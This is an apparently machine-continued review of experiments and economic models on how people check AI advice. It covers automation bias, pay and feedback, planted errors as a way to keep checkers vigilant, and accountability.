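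The last figure overstates how many people the AI misled. The AI's wrong answers were ones many people would have given anyway, and Shaw and Nave did not record what participants thought before they consulted it. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm.

People who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it, and access to AI also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to face more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. People with AI solved about 51% of all the puzzles, so they overestimated themselves by about 26 percentage points, compared with about 20 for people without it.

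Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across the three experiments, wrong answers misled people more if they trusted AI more, and less if they scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed effortful thinking. These are correlations, and ability may matter simply because people who can solve the puzzle themselves can catch the error.

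### Pay and feedback

In the third experiment, 450 people solved puzzles online. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The other group got neither money nor feedback. Among people who consulted the AI, those with incentives and feedback rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, while those without rejected 20.0%.

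The group with pay and feedback also rejected fewer of the AI's right answers (7.8% versus 12.4%). In a signal detection analysis, they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ of 1.2 versus 0.3) and slightly more willing to override the AI (threshold c of 0.8 versus 1.0), but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave varied pay and feedback together, so their experiment cannot show which of the two helped. The improvement also was not specific to checking an AI. On a puzzle without AI, people with pay and feedback were right 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the others. The people with pay and feedback may have worked harder in general, or learned from the feedback to distrust the obvious answer.

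*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested financial incentives without feedback. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that their language model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6%.

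Three of the experiments added stakes for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows results from the experiment where people could choose whether to consult the AI and saw a reminder of the stakes with every question.

| Condition | Declined to answer (%) | Answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
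| No AI, no stakes | 32 | 28 |
| AI available, no stakes | 2 | 11 |
| No AI, stakes | 41 | 27 |
| AI available, stakes | 8 | 16 |

Monetary stakes led people with access to the AI to consult it less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and to give more right answers. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. A wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, so answering was worthwhile only when a person was more likely to be right than wrong. People without AI were right on about 46% of the questions they answered, and people with AI on about 17%. Over the six questions, people without AI lost about 3 cents on average, and people with AI lost about 36 cents.

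Stakes made no significant difference to how often people declined in an experiment that mentioned them only once, at the start. In the same experiment, AI raised people's confidence from 30 to 76 on a scale of 100 when there were no stakes. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, and again people hardly ever declined (1% without stakes and 7% with them).

Pay without feedback therefore helped only a little, although 10 cents is a small sum and larger payments might do more.

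### Trust after a run of right answers

Feedback without pay had a larger effect, but it did not always make people more careful. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students to answer two-option reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. They had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. For some students it argued for the right answer on the first four questions, and for others it argued for the wrong one each time.

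In the third of four experiments, the fifth question was always one the student had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The AI argued for the wrong answer, and the table shows how many students it persuaded.

| The AI's first four answers | Students who learned the right answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who got no feedback were about as easy to persuade whether the AI had been right four times or wrong four times (the difference between 38% and 48% was not significant). Apparently they could not judge the AI's reliability from its arguments. Feedback protected students whose AI had been wrong, but students who learned that the AI had been right four times gave up a correct answer more often than those who got no feedback.

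Shaw and Nave's result may not apply to more accurate AI. Their AI was wrong half the time, so feedback gave people good reason to doubt it. A radiologist who gets feedback on a tool that is right on 95% of scans will mostly learn that it was right, and may be less prepared for its next mistake.

In Jones and colleagues' first two experiments, students were fairly easy to persuade from the start, although the researchers had expected people to start out wary and learn to trust a good AI. The second experiment gave no feedback and ended with a question students were unsure about. On that question, the AI persuaded 90% of the students it had advised correctly and 89% of those it had misled four times.

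The 67% figure also depends on how well the AI argues. When the AI gave only a one-line hint with no reasons, 25% of students who had seen it proved right four times switched to its wrong answer. Most workplace tools are not instructed to win an argument by any means, so they may mislead fewer people.

### Does better AI make people lazier?

If good performance builds trust, a more accurate tool might lead people to try less hard and miss more of its remaining errors. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

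Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practised with it on eight applications, with feedback, before the 32 that counted. The table gives statistically adjusted results for those 32.

| AI accuracy | Recommendations followed (%) | Correct decisions (%) | Seconds per application |
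|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3 | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 53 | 75.4 | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74 | 74.4 | 18.8 |
| Almost 100% | 85 | 84.8 | 18.8 |

Recruiters spent much less time on each application with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, and followed it more often. Dell'Acqua concludes that better AI can lead to worse joint decisions because people stop making an effort. But the difference in correct decisions was only one point and could easily be due to chance (p = .52). A second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it on a ten-point scale, was about 0.2 points higher with the 75% AI (p = .05 or .06, depending on the adjustments).

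The evidence on effort is also ambiguous. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, so the better tool does not seem to have made them lazier. The worse tool made recruiters slower, but they did not click on significantly more sections of the applications. They may have spent the extra time wondering whether to believe the AI.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have done much better by accepting all its recommendations. They overrode about a quarter of them, although only 15% were wrong. Collins also notes that the instructions described one tool as having performed "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the other as having performed "well" with "some mistakes". This wording may have influenced recruiters more than the percentages did. Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment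 would reproduce the difference in accuracy, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

In the experiment, recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly more correct decisions than recruiters with no AI. In the passage Collins quotes from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick writes that they made worse decisions.

Jones and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for part of Dell'Acqua's theory, because students who had seen the AI proved right were much more likely to accept its next error. But the experiment did not measure effort, so it cannot show that the students had stopped trying.

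### Rare errors, first numbers and short deadlines

Even people who are trying can miss errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare events vigilance, and have studied it since wartime radar operators began missing signals late in their shifts. A radiologist with a 95% accurate tool has to stay alert through long runs of correct answers to catch the few mistakes. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters spent less time on the later applications, but their accuracy did not fall. The experiment was a weak test of vigilance, though, because it lasted only about an hour and the AI erred often.

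Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues tested how well teams of researchers could reproduce published social science findings and spot errors in them in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026). Teams that used AI assistance found fewer major errors than teams without it, and the assistance brought no measurable advantage. This is consistent with a loss of vigilance, but it could also be because working with a chatbot left researchers less time to examine the data themselves.

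An AI's answer can also affect people's judgement by giving them a starting point. In anchoring, the first figure that people see pulls their own estimate towards it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. A common measure of such influence is the weight of advice:

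weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert then says 50%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. This weight can't be calculated when the first estimate and the advice are the same, so Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much the final answers depended on each. The answers depended nearly as much on the AI's estimate as on the expert's own first estimate.

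This influence can be reasonable. Averaging two estimates makes sense if they are independent and about equally good, and people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice, less than the 50% that averaging would require. The evidence of harm is clearer in cases where a wrong suggestion changed an answer that an expert had got right alone. This happened about 7% of the time, similar to the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies.

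Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The limit did not make experts abandon right answers more often, but when they did abandon one, their new answer was further from the truth. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight. In earlier experiments, time pressure sometimes increased reliance on automation and sometimes reduced it.

Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, helps explain the mixed results. Some participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. On puzzles without AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers about equally often with the limit (72.3%) and without it (74.6%).

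The deadline did more to keep people from finding the right answer after they rejected a wrong one. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they found the right answer in about 20% of cases and replaced one wrong answer with another in 7%. Under time pressure, these figures were 6% and 14%. Some of the failures may be people who ran out of time, because Shaw and Nave counted a missing answer as wrong. Still, people in a hurry may be suspicious enough to reject a wrong suggestion but have no time to find a better one.

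### Reluctance to disagree

People sometimes follow AI advice that they can see is wrong. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, modelled their studies on classic conformity research, in which people gave obviously wrong answers to agree with a group. They asked 1,445 crowd-workers, who do small online jobs for pay, to classify images. The tasks were simple enough for people to do perfectly without help, but substantial percentages of workers still followed wrong recommendations from an AI.

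*Turning Off Your Better Judgement* (2023), an earlier report on the first three studies, found that workers followed the wrong recommendations on between 8.8% and 26.5% of tasks. They were more likely to follow a wrong recommendation from an AI than an identical one from a person. Jones and colleagues found a similar preference in their fourth experiment, where AI advisers persuaded students 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

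Liel and Zalmanson argue that workers are reluctant to contradict algorithms because algorithms have legitimacy at work. Workers' discomfort at disagreeing with the AI statistically accounted for part of their tendency to follow it. The researchers measured this discomfort rather than assigning it at random, so it may not have caused the conformity. Workers followed the AI less when they thought their decisions would greatly affect real life, which suggests that many could resist the pressure when they saw a reason to.

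Crowd-workers may feel more pressure to accept AI suggestions than senior professionals do, since they may fear losing pay if they contradict a client's software. Workplace norms can also discourage people from relying on AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers gained less from an AI's advice when others could see how much they relied on it.

### When accepting is the sensible choice

Some unchecked acceptance may be good judgement. On Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account, checking a tool that is usually right makes sense only when it is worth the effort. Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Wharton Executive Education (2026) notes that deferring to AI may be rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate.

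This reading explains why people who rarely overrule AI can still do well. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions with advice from two AI systems, and only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both. They were right on little more than a third of the questions alone and on 81.7% with the AI systems, which was better than always choosing whichever system had the better answer. In the *Barriers to AI Adoption* experiment, no worker alone was more accurate than the AI, which was right 85% of the time, and every worker benefited from its advice. Dell'Acqua's recruiters accepted too little of the advice from the 85%-accurate AI, so deferring too much was not their main problem.

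Reasonable trust in the AI also explains much of Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Participants had good reason to expect ChatGPT to be better at puzzles than they were, and nothing indicated otherwise. Even with an AI that was wrong half the time, they solved slightly more puzzles on average than people without one.

Relying on the AI may have been sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it could not have been, because the AI was almost always wrong on their film questions. But participants did not know this, and they got no feedback that would have shown it. Someone who assumes that an AI knows about films may reasonably prefer its answer to a hazy memory. Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, which judges people by what they could have known, would count much of this reliance as appropriate. The effect of stakes also fits this explanation, since people should make more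 effort when a wrong answer costs them money.

This reading explains less well why people accept wrong suggestions when they have clear evidence that the AI is unreliable. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people saw from feedback that the AI was often wrong, had money to gain, and could check the puzzles quickly. When they consulted the AI, they still accepted 58% of its wrong answers, although they got only about 36% of puzzles wrong without it. The comparison is rough because people may have consulted the AI on the puzzles they found hardest.

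The participants' choices in Jones and colleagues' experiments are even harder to defend as sensible. If there are only two options and an adviser has been wrong four times in a row, it is probably best to choose the option it didn't suggest. Yet in the first experiment, where students saw the right answer after every question, an AI with that record persuaded 61% of them to switch to its answer on a fifth question they were unsure about. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

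This interpretation fits Liel and Zalmanson's workers least well. They could see the right answer at a glance, so accepting the AI's wrong one saved them no work. Agreeing might still have been sensible if they wanted to protect their pay by keeping a client happy, but in that case a clearer explanation or an easier check would not have changed their answer.

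## Can pay keep people checking when AI errors are rare?

If people accept AI suggestions unchecked because checking is not worth the effort to them, an employer could make checking more worthwhile by paying for good decisions. Whether this works depends on exactly what the employer rewards and how often the AI is wrong.

### The discount for effort

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe someone who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the task herself. Either way, she gains γ if the final answer is right and loses β if it is wrong. Solving the task also costs her effort worth λ. She accepts the AI's answer if doing so is worth at least as much to her as solving:

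γ × P(AI right) − β × P(AI wrong) ≥ γ × P(human right) − β × P(human wrong) − λ

Since the chance of being wrong is one minus the chance of being right, this simplifies to:

P(AI right) ≥ P(human right) − λ/(γ + β)

The last term is how much less accurate than her the AI can be before she would rather make the effort to solve the problem herself. Suppose that γ and β are both 1, λ is 0.2, and she is right 80% of the time. The term is then 0.2/2, or 10 percentage points, so she accepts any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. At exactly 70%, accepting is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to her, and solving is worth 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the stakes were ten times as high, with γ and β both 10, the term would shrink to one point.

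Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives, because a fully rational and informed person will defer to an AI that is less accurate than she is. But the effort of checking matters too, and saving it is a problem only if the decision matters more to others than to her. A missed bleed, for example, usually harms the patient far more than the radiologist.

An employer can offset the discount by paying a bonus, θ, for each task she solves correctly herself. The right-hand side of the rule becomes P(human right) + [θ × P(human right) − λ]/(γ + β). In the example, a bonus of 0.25 makes her choose whichever is more accurate, herself or the AI. A bonus of 0.5 is too large, because she will then reject an AI that is right 85% of the time even though she is right only 80% of the time.

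### Two bonuses compared

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea with 180 people recruited online, who had to say what distorted photographs showed. Each person had five minutes for up to 30 images and saw the AI's answer and confidence. The researchers chose ten images on which people did better than the AI, ten on which the AI did better, and ten on which they were about equal. Of the three groups, one earned a flat bonus for every image they solved correctly themselves. Another earned a larger bonus, but only for images where the AI's confidence was below 50%. The most anyone could earn was the same in all three groups.

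| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it oneself | None | 3p | 6p if AI unsure |
| Accuracy, all images (%) | 64.3 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI (%) | 49.9 | 48.2 | 57.3 |
| Accuracy where the AI beat people (%) | 81.4 | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| AI's answer accepted outright, all images (%) | 50.5 | 13.0 | 19.9 |
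| AI's answer accepted outright where the AI beat people (%) | 73.4 | 29.7 | 52.3 |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept far fewer of the AI's answers outright. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by about 7.5 percentage points on the images where people could beat the AI, which is where the researchers wanted the extra effort to go. It also made people reject more good advice, but their accuracy still rose on the images where the advice was good, so the main drawback was unnecessary work.

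The flat bonus encouraged people to game the scheme. Participants offered it chose to solve an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% in the group without a bonus. Some of these matches must be honest, because two right answers are always the same, but several participants said they had clicked "solve" just to collect the money.

The evidence that either bonus changed overall accuracy is weak. With 60 people in each group, a one-point difference could easily be chance. Holstein and colleagues report p-values below .001, but their t-statistic for the targeted bonus (5.0) is about ten times what an effect of this size would normally produce with so few people. Their test gave more weight to people with more precise scores, and it seems to have counted those weights as extra participants. On an ordinary test, even the 7.5-point gain would not be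 significant (p of about .17). The fall in acceptance is large enough that it remains significant after this correction.

People with the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load than those without a bonus, and finished fewer images than those with the flat bonus. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images finished gives roughly 16 right answers per person without a bonus, 17 with the flat bonus and 15 with the targeted one. The targeted bonus might therefore not help an employer with a long queue of cases.

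The AI in this experiment was wrong on about half of the images, so people had plenty to correct. If a tool is right 99% of the time, hardly anyone can beat it by solving every task alone, and paying people to try would make decisions worse. A checker is then useful only if she looks for the tool's rare mistakes and leaves its correct answers alone.

### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that motivating people to oversee an AI costs more as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises the argument, and a simple case of its model shows how it works.

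Suppose an AI makes an error on a share p of tasks. A checker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 and catches a share e of the errors. The effort costs her e²/2, so each extra bit of care costs more than the last. The employer pays R for each correct output. An output is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses it, so her expected gain per task is:

R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

A small increase in e raises her expected pay at a rate of Rp and her costs at a rate of e, so she stops at e = Rp. To get her to catch half of the errors, the employer has to set R at 0.5/p.

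| AI error rate | Pay per correct output (R) | Expected pay without checking | Extra pay from catching half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.5 | 0.25 |

Checking takes effort that the checker values at 0.125, and it earns her an extra 0.25 in every row. The rest of her pay rewards her for answers the AI got right. Inspecting only a random tenth of the outputs does not solve the problem, because the employer would have to pay ten times as much for each correct output it inspects to give her the same incentive.

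According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, a firm may rationally delay adopting better AI, use it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

In practice, people may stop checking altogether instead of gradually doing less. In the simple case, the first moment of attention is no burden, so the checker always does a little. Suppose we also subtract 0.1e from her payoff for the burden of switching her attention to the task. Her effort is then Rp − 0.1, and if R is 5 she stops checking completely once the error rate falls to 2%. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, find similar abrupt changes in a broader model, where workers can do a task themselves, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Two workers who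 differ only slightly in their ability to spot errors can make opposite choices, and an employer who sees only their results may not know why one of them has become less reliable.

### Ways round the paradox

Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. They also consider more complex rules, such as bonuses for overall accuracy or for agreeing with other workers. For a risk-neutral worker, the lower limit they derive on expected payment under these rules grows with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples.

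The proof for the elaborate rules assumes that a single rule must work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can do better. In the simple case with an error rate of 1%, a bonus of about 82 for each batch of 100 outputs without a mistake would also lead the checker to catch half of the errors. This would cost the employer about 50 per batch on average, compared with about 50 per output when paying for each correct output. But to know when the bonus was due, the employer would have to find out whether all 100 outputs were right, and it hired the checker to do that work.

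The proofs also assume that pay cannot fall below zero. If the employer could fine the checker 50 for each wrong output when the error rate is 1%, she would again catch half of the errors, and the fines would average only 0.25 per task, which a slightly higher basic wage would offset. But each fine would be 400 times the cost of her effort on a task, and she would sometimes have to pay it even after checking carefully. At an error rate of 0.1%, the fine would have to be 500. Few people could afford to risk such fines, although the threat of dismissal may work similarly for those who have to justify their decisions.

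A more practical option is to use AI with predictable weaknesses, which the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends. Suppose a tool is wrong on 1% of scans and all its errors fall within one recognisable tenth of them. The error rate within that tenth is 10%, so paying 5 for each correct report there is enough to catch half of the errors. Holstein and colleagues' targeted bonus uses the same principle, but it relies on the AI's low confidence to mark the cases that need attention, so it cannot help with errors that the AI makes confidently.

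### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose a remedy that works even if nobody can predict where the AI will fail. The employer plants errors in a small share of the tasks and pays the checker a bonus for each one she corrects. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, extra effort raises her expected pay at a rate of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Her effort is therefore 0.5 whether the AI's own error rate is 10% or 0.1%. The bonuses cost the employer an average of 0.25 per task. Because the checker cannot tell planted errors from real ones, she also catches half of the real ones.

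Airports have used a similar method for years without the bonus. Many project stored images of bombs and other threats into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. Some of the projected images look artificial, and screeners find a threat more easily when it fits badly with the other objects in the bag.

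For the same reason, planted AI errors have to look natural. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output or reusing its past mistakes. Past mistakes are more convincing, but the employer needs a stock of them. Altered outputs are easier to produce in large numbers, but a change can be so small that a careful checker reasonably lets it pass, or so large that she notices it without trying.

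The scheme can still work if the checker is somewhat suspicious. Her effort on an ordinary-looking task depends on how likely she thinks it is to contain a planted error. If she puts this at 4% instead of 5%, her effort on that task falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can always recognise the planted errors, her effort on all other tasks falls to zero, and the employer will be paying her for catching planted errors while she ignores the real ones.

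The model also leaves out false alarms, since it assumes the checker never changes a right answer. On a yes-or-no task, a real checker could collect every bonus by reversing every suggestion, which would earn her 0.5 per task for no effort with the figures above. To prevent this, the employer would have to include cases it knows the AI got right and deduct money for changing them.

*EduPanel* (2026) describes a system of language models that rates teaching videos, and a test in which experts checked ratings that included planted mistakes. The experts caught 44% of the mistakes and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of the mistakes in which the system had reported something that was not there, and 40% of those in which it had missed something. They often noticed a problem without acting on it, and revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of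 cases without one. A bonus for catching planted errors should therefore depend on the final decision, because registering a doubt does not correct an error if the decision stays the same.

Planting errors in live work is also risky. Suppose a hospital adds errors to 5% of 1,000 scans when the tool's own error rate is 0.1%. A radiologist who catches half of the planted errors will miss 25, while the tool itself will have made about one error. The hospital knows which errors it planted, but it must reverse them before anyone treats the patients. Using old scans with confirmed diagnoses avoids this danger but gives radiologists more scans to read. Either way, the tool will seem right about 95% of the time instead of 99.9%, which may lead radiologists to override it too readily.

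People who catch planted errors may still miss other kinds. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives the example of reviewers checking research by AI systems. An organisation could plant a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test, but the results would measure how well reviewers detect those mistakes, not how well they detect "errors no one thought to seed". If reviewers learn which kinds of error earn a bonus, they may look less carefully for the rest.

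The method also requires a known right answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied raters who choose the better of two AI responses so that developers can train models on their preferences. They argue that expert checks are a poor way to monitor this work, partly because raters differ from one another. A rater who disagrees with an expert may have been careless or may have different tastes.

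### Do people respond to pay as the models assume?

The models assume that a checker knows how often the AI errs and adjusts her effort accordingly. People do adjust their effort in similar ways. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI was confident. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment spent less time on each application when their AI was more accurate, although the experiment did not establish why.

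But people may misjudge how good the AI is. In the simple case, someone paid 50 per correct output should put in an effort of 0.5 when the error rate is 1%. If she believes the rate is 0.1%, she will put in only 0.05. Qi and Wang (2026) study this in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, using a model where workers divide limited time among many projects. Workers who judge the AI accurately spend less effort on each project as it improves, but they finish more projects and total performance rises. Workers who overrate the AI cut their effort too far, so over some range total performance falls as the AI improves.

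Qi and Wang's result usefully corrects the contracting paradox by showing that less checking is not always a loss. A radiologist who spends less time on each scan can read more of them, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does. The result also suggests telling workers how accurate the AI is, which costs less than a bonus. Employers have less need to do this if they plant errors, because the checker's incentive then depends on the number of planted errors.

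Simply paying people for accuracy has had modest effects in experiments. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, pay and feedback together made people reject more of the AI's wrong answers, but they still accepted most of them. In the version of the film quiz where AI advice appeared automatically, Marcoccia and colleagues found that stakes of 10 cents raised the share of right answers from 7% to only 14%.

Larger penalties might be more effective. A 2026 entry in the AEA RCT Registry, entitled *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, describes a trial by economists at Clemson University, with 400 planned participants who count objects in pictures. They earn 25 cents for a right answer and lose 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for a wrong one. Under Holstein and colleagues' rule, raising the penalty from 12.5 to 37.5 cents should shrink the discount for effort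 by 40%. The registration, last updated in September 2026, gives no results.

The AI errs too often in all of these experiments to reproduce the conditions of the paradox. Even in the Clemson trial, it is wrong a third of the time.

Yin and colleagues tested their remedy only on simulated workers. It cut the budget needed for equally precise statistical estimates by about 80% on a survey dataset and 70% on a protein dataset. It also did better than the alternatives when the simulated workers responded to bonuses only 25% to 75% as strongly as expected. But these workers followed the model's equations, so they never resented the planted errors or learned to recognise them. A direct test would pay real checkers for catching planted errors, keep the AI's own errors rare, and count how many of those the checkers caught.

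### Pride and interest in the work

Many people check carefully because they care about their patients or take pride in doing their job well. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative warns that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Whether this is true depends on what people take pride in.

If a radiologist's satisfaction comes from catching errors, it motivates her less as errors become rare, just as pay for accuracy does. Suppose each error she catches gives her satisfaction worth 5, and she earns nothing extra for accuracy. Her effort is then 5p, which is 0.5 when the AI errs on 10% of scans and 0.005 when it errs on 0.1%. But if she values thoroughness for its own sake, her effort doesn't depend on the error rate. If thoroughness is worth 0.3e to her, her effort is 0.3 even with a nearly perfect tool. A hospital that praises people only for spectacular catches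 encourages pride in catching errors, which motivates the least checking when errors are rare.

Holstein and colleagues review earlier research on people who do small jobs online. In that research, Liang and colleagues found that the effect of financial rewards on effort depended on how interested workers already were in the task, and Ho and colleagues found that pay for performance improved quality only on tasks where trying harder made a difference. For example, a bonus will not help a radiologist who cannot recognise a subtle bleed however long she looks. Holstein and colleagues add that the payments in their own study could not reproduce the career prospects, relationships with colleagues and professional commitment that motivate people in ordinary jobs.

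Working with AI may make people less interested in what they do. Holstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which working with generative AI improved people's performance but undermined their intrinsic motivation. Employers therefore can't assume that people who took pride in doing a task will take the same pride in checking an AI's work on it.

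## Does holding people accountable make them check better?

An organisation that can't easily pay people to catch rare errors can still hold them accountable, which means making them expect to have to justify their decisions to someone who can reward or punish them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied accountability since the 1980s, told Beck (2017) that it almost always influences how people decide, but that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make them more self-critical and more resistant to bias. Managers and lawmakers are often less sceptical and treat accountability as a cure for careless checking.

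### Accountable for what, and when?

Suppose a radiologist signs off a head scan on which an AI tool has missed a small bleed. Under outcome accountability, her hospital asks whether the report was right. Under process accountability, it asks how she reached her conclusion, for example whether she went through every slice and compared the scan with an older one. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock's *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* describes choosing between the two as a decision that managers in companies and public bodies often face.

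Holding people accountable for either their outcomes or their method can fail to make them check carefully. If the tool is right 95% of the time, a radiologist who signs every report without reading it will still have a good record on outcomes. If she has to document her method instead, she may scroll through every slice without paying attention.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias and when it has no effect or makes bias worse. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy and about how people reach their judgements, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

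These conditions work by removing easier ways to satisfy the audience. People who know what their audience thinks can just agree with it. If they don't know, they have to anticipate objections by looking for weaknesses in their own reasoning. People who have already committed to a decision tend to defend it. A radiologist who knows that colleagues will discuss some of this week's scans has a reason to look again before she signs a report. If the hospital asks for her reasons only after a complaint, she has a reason to defend the report she signed.

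More thought does not guarantee a better judgement. In some of the experiments, accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details, perhaps because they wanted to show that they had considered everything. A radiologist who expects to be questioned might treat a harmless irregularity on a clear scan as a possible bleed.

Lerner and Tetlock's conditions are also hard to meet at work. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that people usually know who will judge them and often know what that person wants. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) tested this with staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information. A radiologist who answers to the manager who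 bought the AI tool may therefore become less willing to contradict the tool.

### Experiments with automation and AI

Much of the direct evidence comes from simulated flying. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when something needed a response. The aid failed to report six events out of 100 and gave six wrong instructions. Students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

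Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to report, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Those who said the aid had let them offload responsibility made more errors of both types, with correlations of 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for wrong instructions. But they were asked about responsibility after the task, so some may have been describing what they had done rather than an attitude that caused it.

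In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is the best experimental evidence that accountability can improve checking. It suggests that organisations should hold people accountable for the quality of their decisions, not just their speed.

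Formal responsibility may not make people check properly if their organisation rewards speed. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government used an automated system between 2016 and 2019 to find people who had supposedly received too much in welfare payments. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices. The EU data protection supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) reports that many staff processed notices without a proper review because targets rewarded the number they issued.

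The results with professional pilots are less clear. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe the same pattern among students and pilots in an earlier report, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996).

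Pilots may already feel so responsible for their passengers that a researcher's demand for an explanation adds little. If so, holding people accountable would help mainly where they don't yet feel responsible. But the link between feeling accountable and checking is a correlation that the researchers found after the experiment. Conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more, so making careless pilots feel accountable might not make them check more.

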